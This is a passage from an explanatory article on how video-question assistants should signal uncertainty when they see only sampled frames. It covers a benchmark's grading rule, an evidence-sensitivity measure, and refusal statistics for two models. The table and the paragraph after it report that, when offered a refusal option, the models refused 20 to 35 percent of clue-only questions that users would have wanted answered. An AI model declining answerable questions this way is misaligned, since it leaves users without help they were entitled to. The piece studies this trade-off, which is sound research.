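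Tests don't always distinguish false denials from abstentions. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which uses physics questions about videos, has a language model classify each reply as an answer or an abstention. Its instructions count "neither" or "none" as an abstention when the question asks for a specific choice. Under that rule, a reply that wrongly rejects both possibilities would count as an abstention. To measure false denials, a test has to record what each reply claims about the video and check whether the claim is true.

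### Whether hedging makes an assistant useless

One objection to having an assistant add its frame rate to every answer is that users would soon stop reading the warning. Many would also prefer a quick answer that is usually right.

This is a good objection to constant hedging. A warning on every reply doesn't help users decide which replies to doubt. Zhang and colleagues have a measure that reflects this:

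evidence sensitivity = 100 × I(L; R) / H(L).

L is how much evidence the video provides (enough, a clue or nothing), and R is the type of reply (a definite answer, a hedged guess or a refusal). H(L) is the user's uncertainty about L before seeing the reply, and I(L; R) is how much the type of reply reduces that uncertainty. A model scores zero if it hedges every reply or answers every question definitely. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 18.2 with an ordinary prompt and 44.9 when the prompt offered all three types of reply.

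Offering those choices didn't make the newer models hopelessly cautious.

| | GPT-6.1 Terra: ordinary prompt | Three choices | Gemini 3.8 Flash: ordinary prompt | Three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct definite answers when the video settled the question | 97.7% | 92.4% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Refusals when the video offered nothing | 47.9% | 78.0% | 39.4% | 86.2% |

With the three choices, the two models refused no more than 0.5 percent of the questions the video settled. The objection is stronger for questions where the video gave only a clue. GPT-6.1 Terra refused 20 percent of these and Gemini refused 35 percent, and in those cases a user who would have welcomed a good guess did not get one.

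An assistant can also limit its warnings to denials of things that could easily fall between frames or be too small to make out. Answers like "Yes, at 1:12" or "No, the street isn't covered in snow" don't need a warning.

If the software can load more frames, searching them is often better than giving a hedged answer. A 30-second wait like VideoBrain's may be too long for a casual question but worthwhile for someone checking whether a video shows a safety hazard. The more harm a wrong "no" could do, the surer the model should be before it gives one.

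It is uncertain whether a warning would lead people to check the video. Møller and colleagues couldn't test this because they told their deceiving assistant never to hedge. In a follow-up, the assistant could tell half of the participants that there are gaps between the frames it sees. Researchers could then compare how many in each group open the video before accepting a "no".
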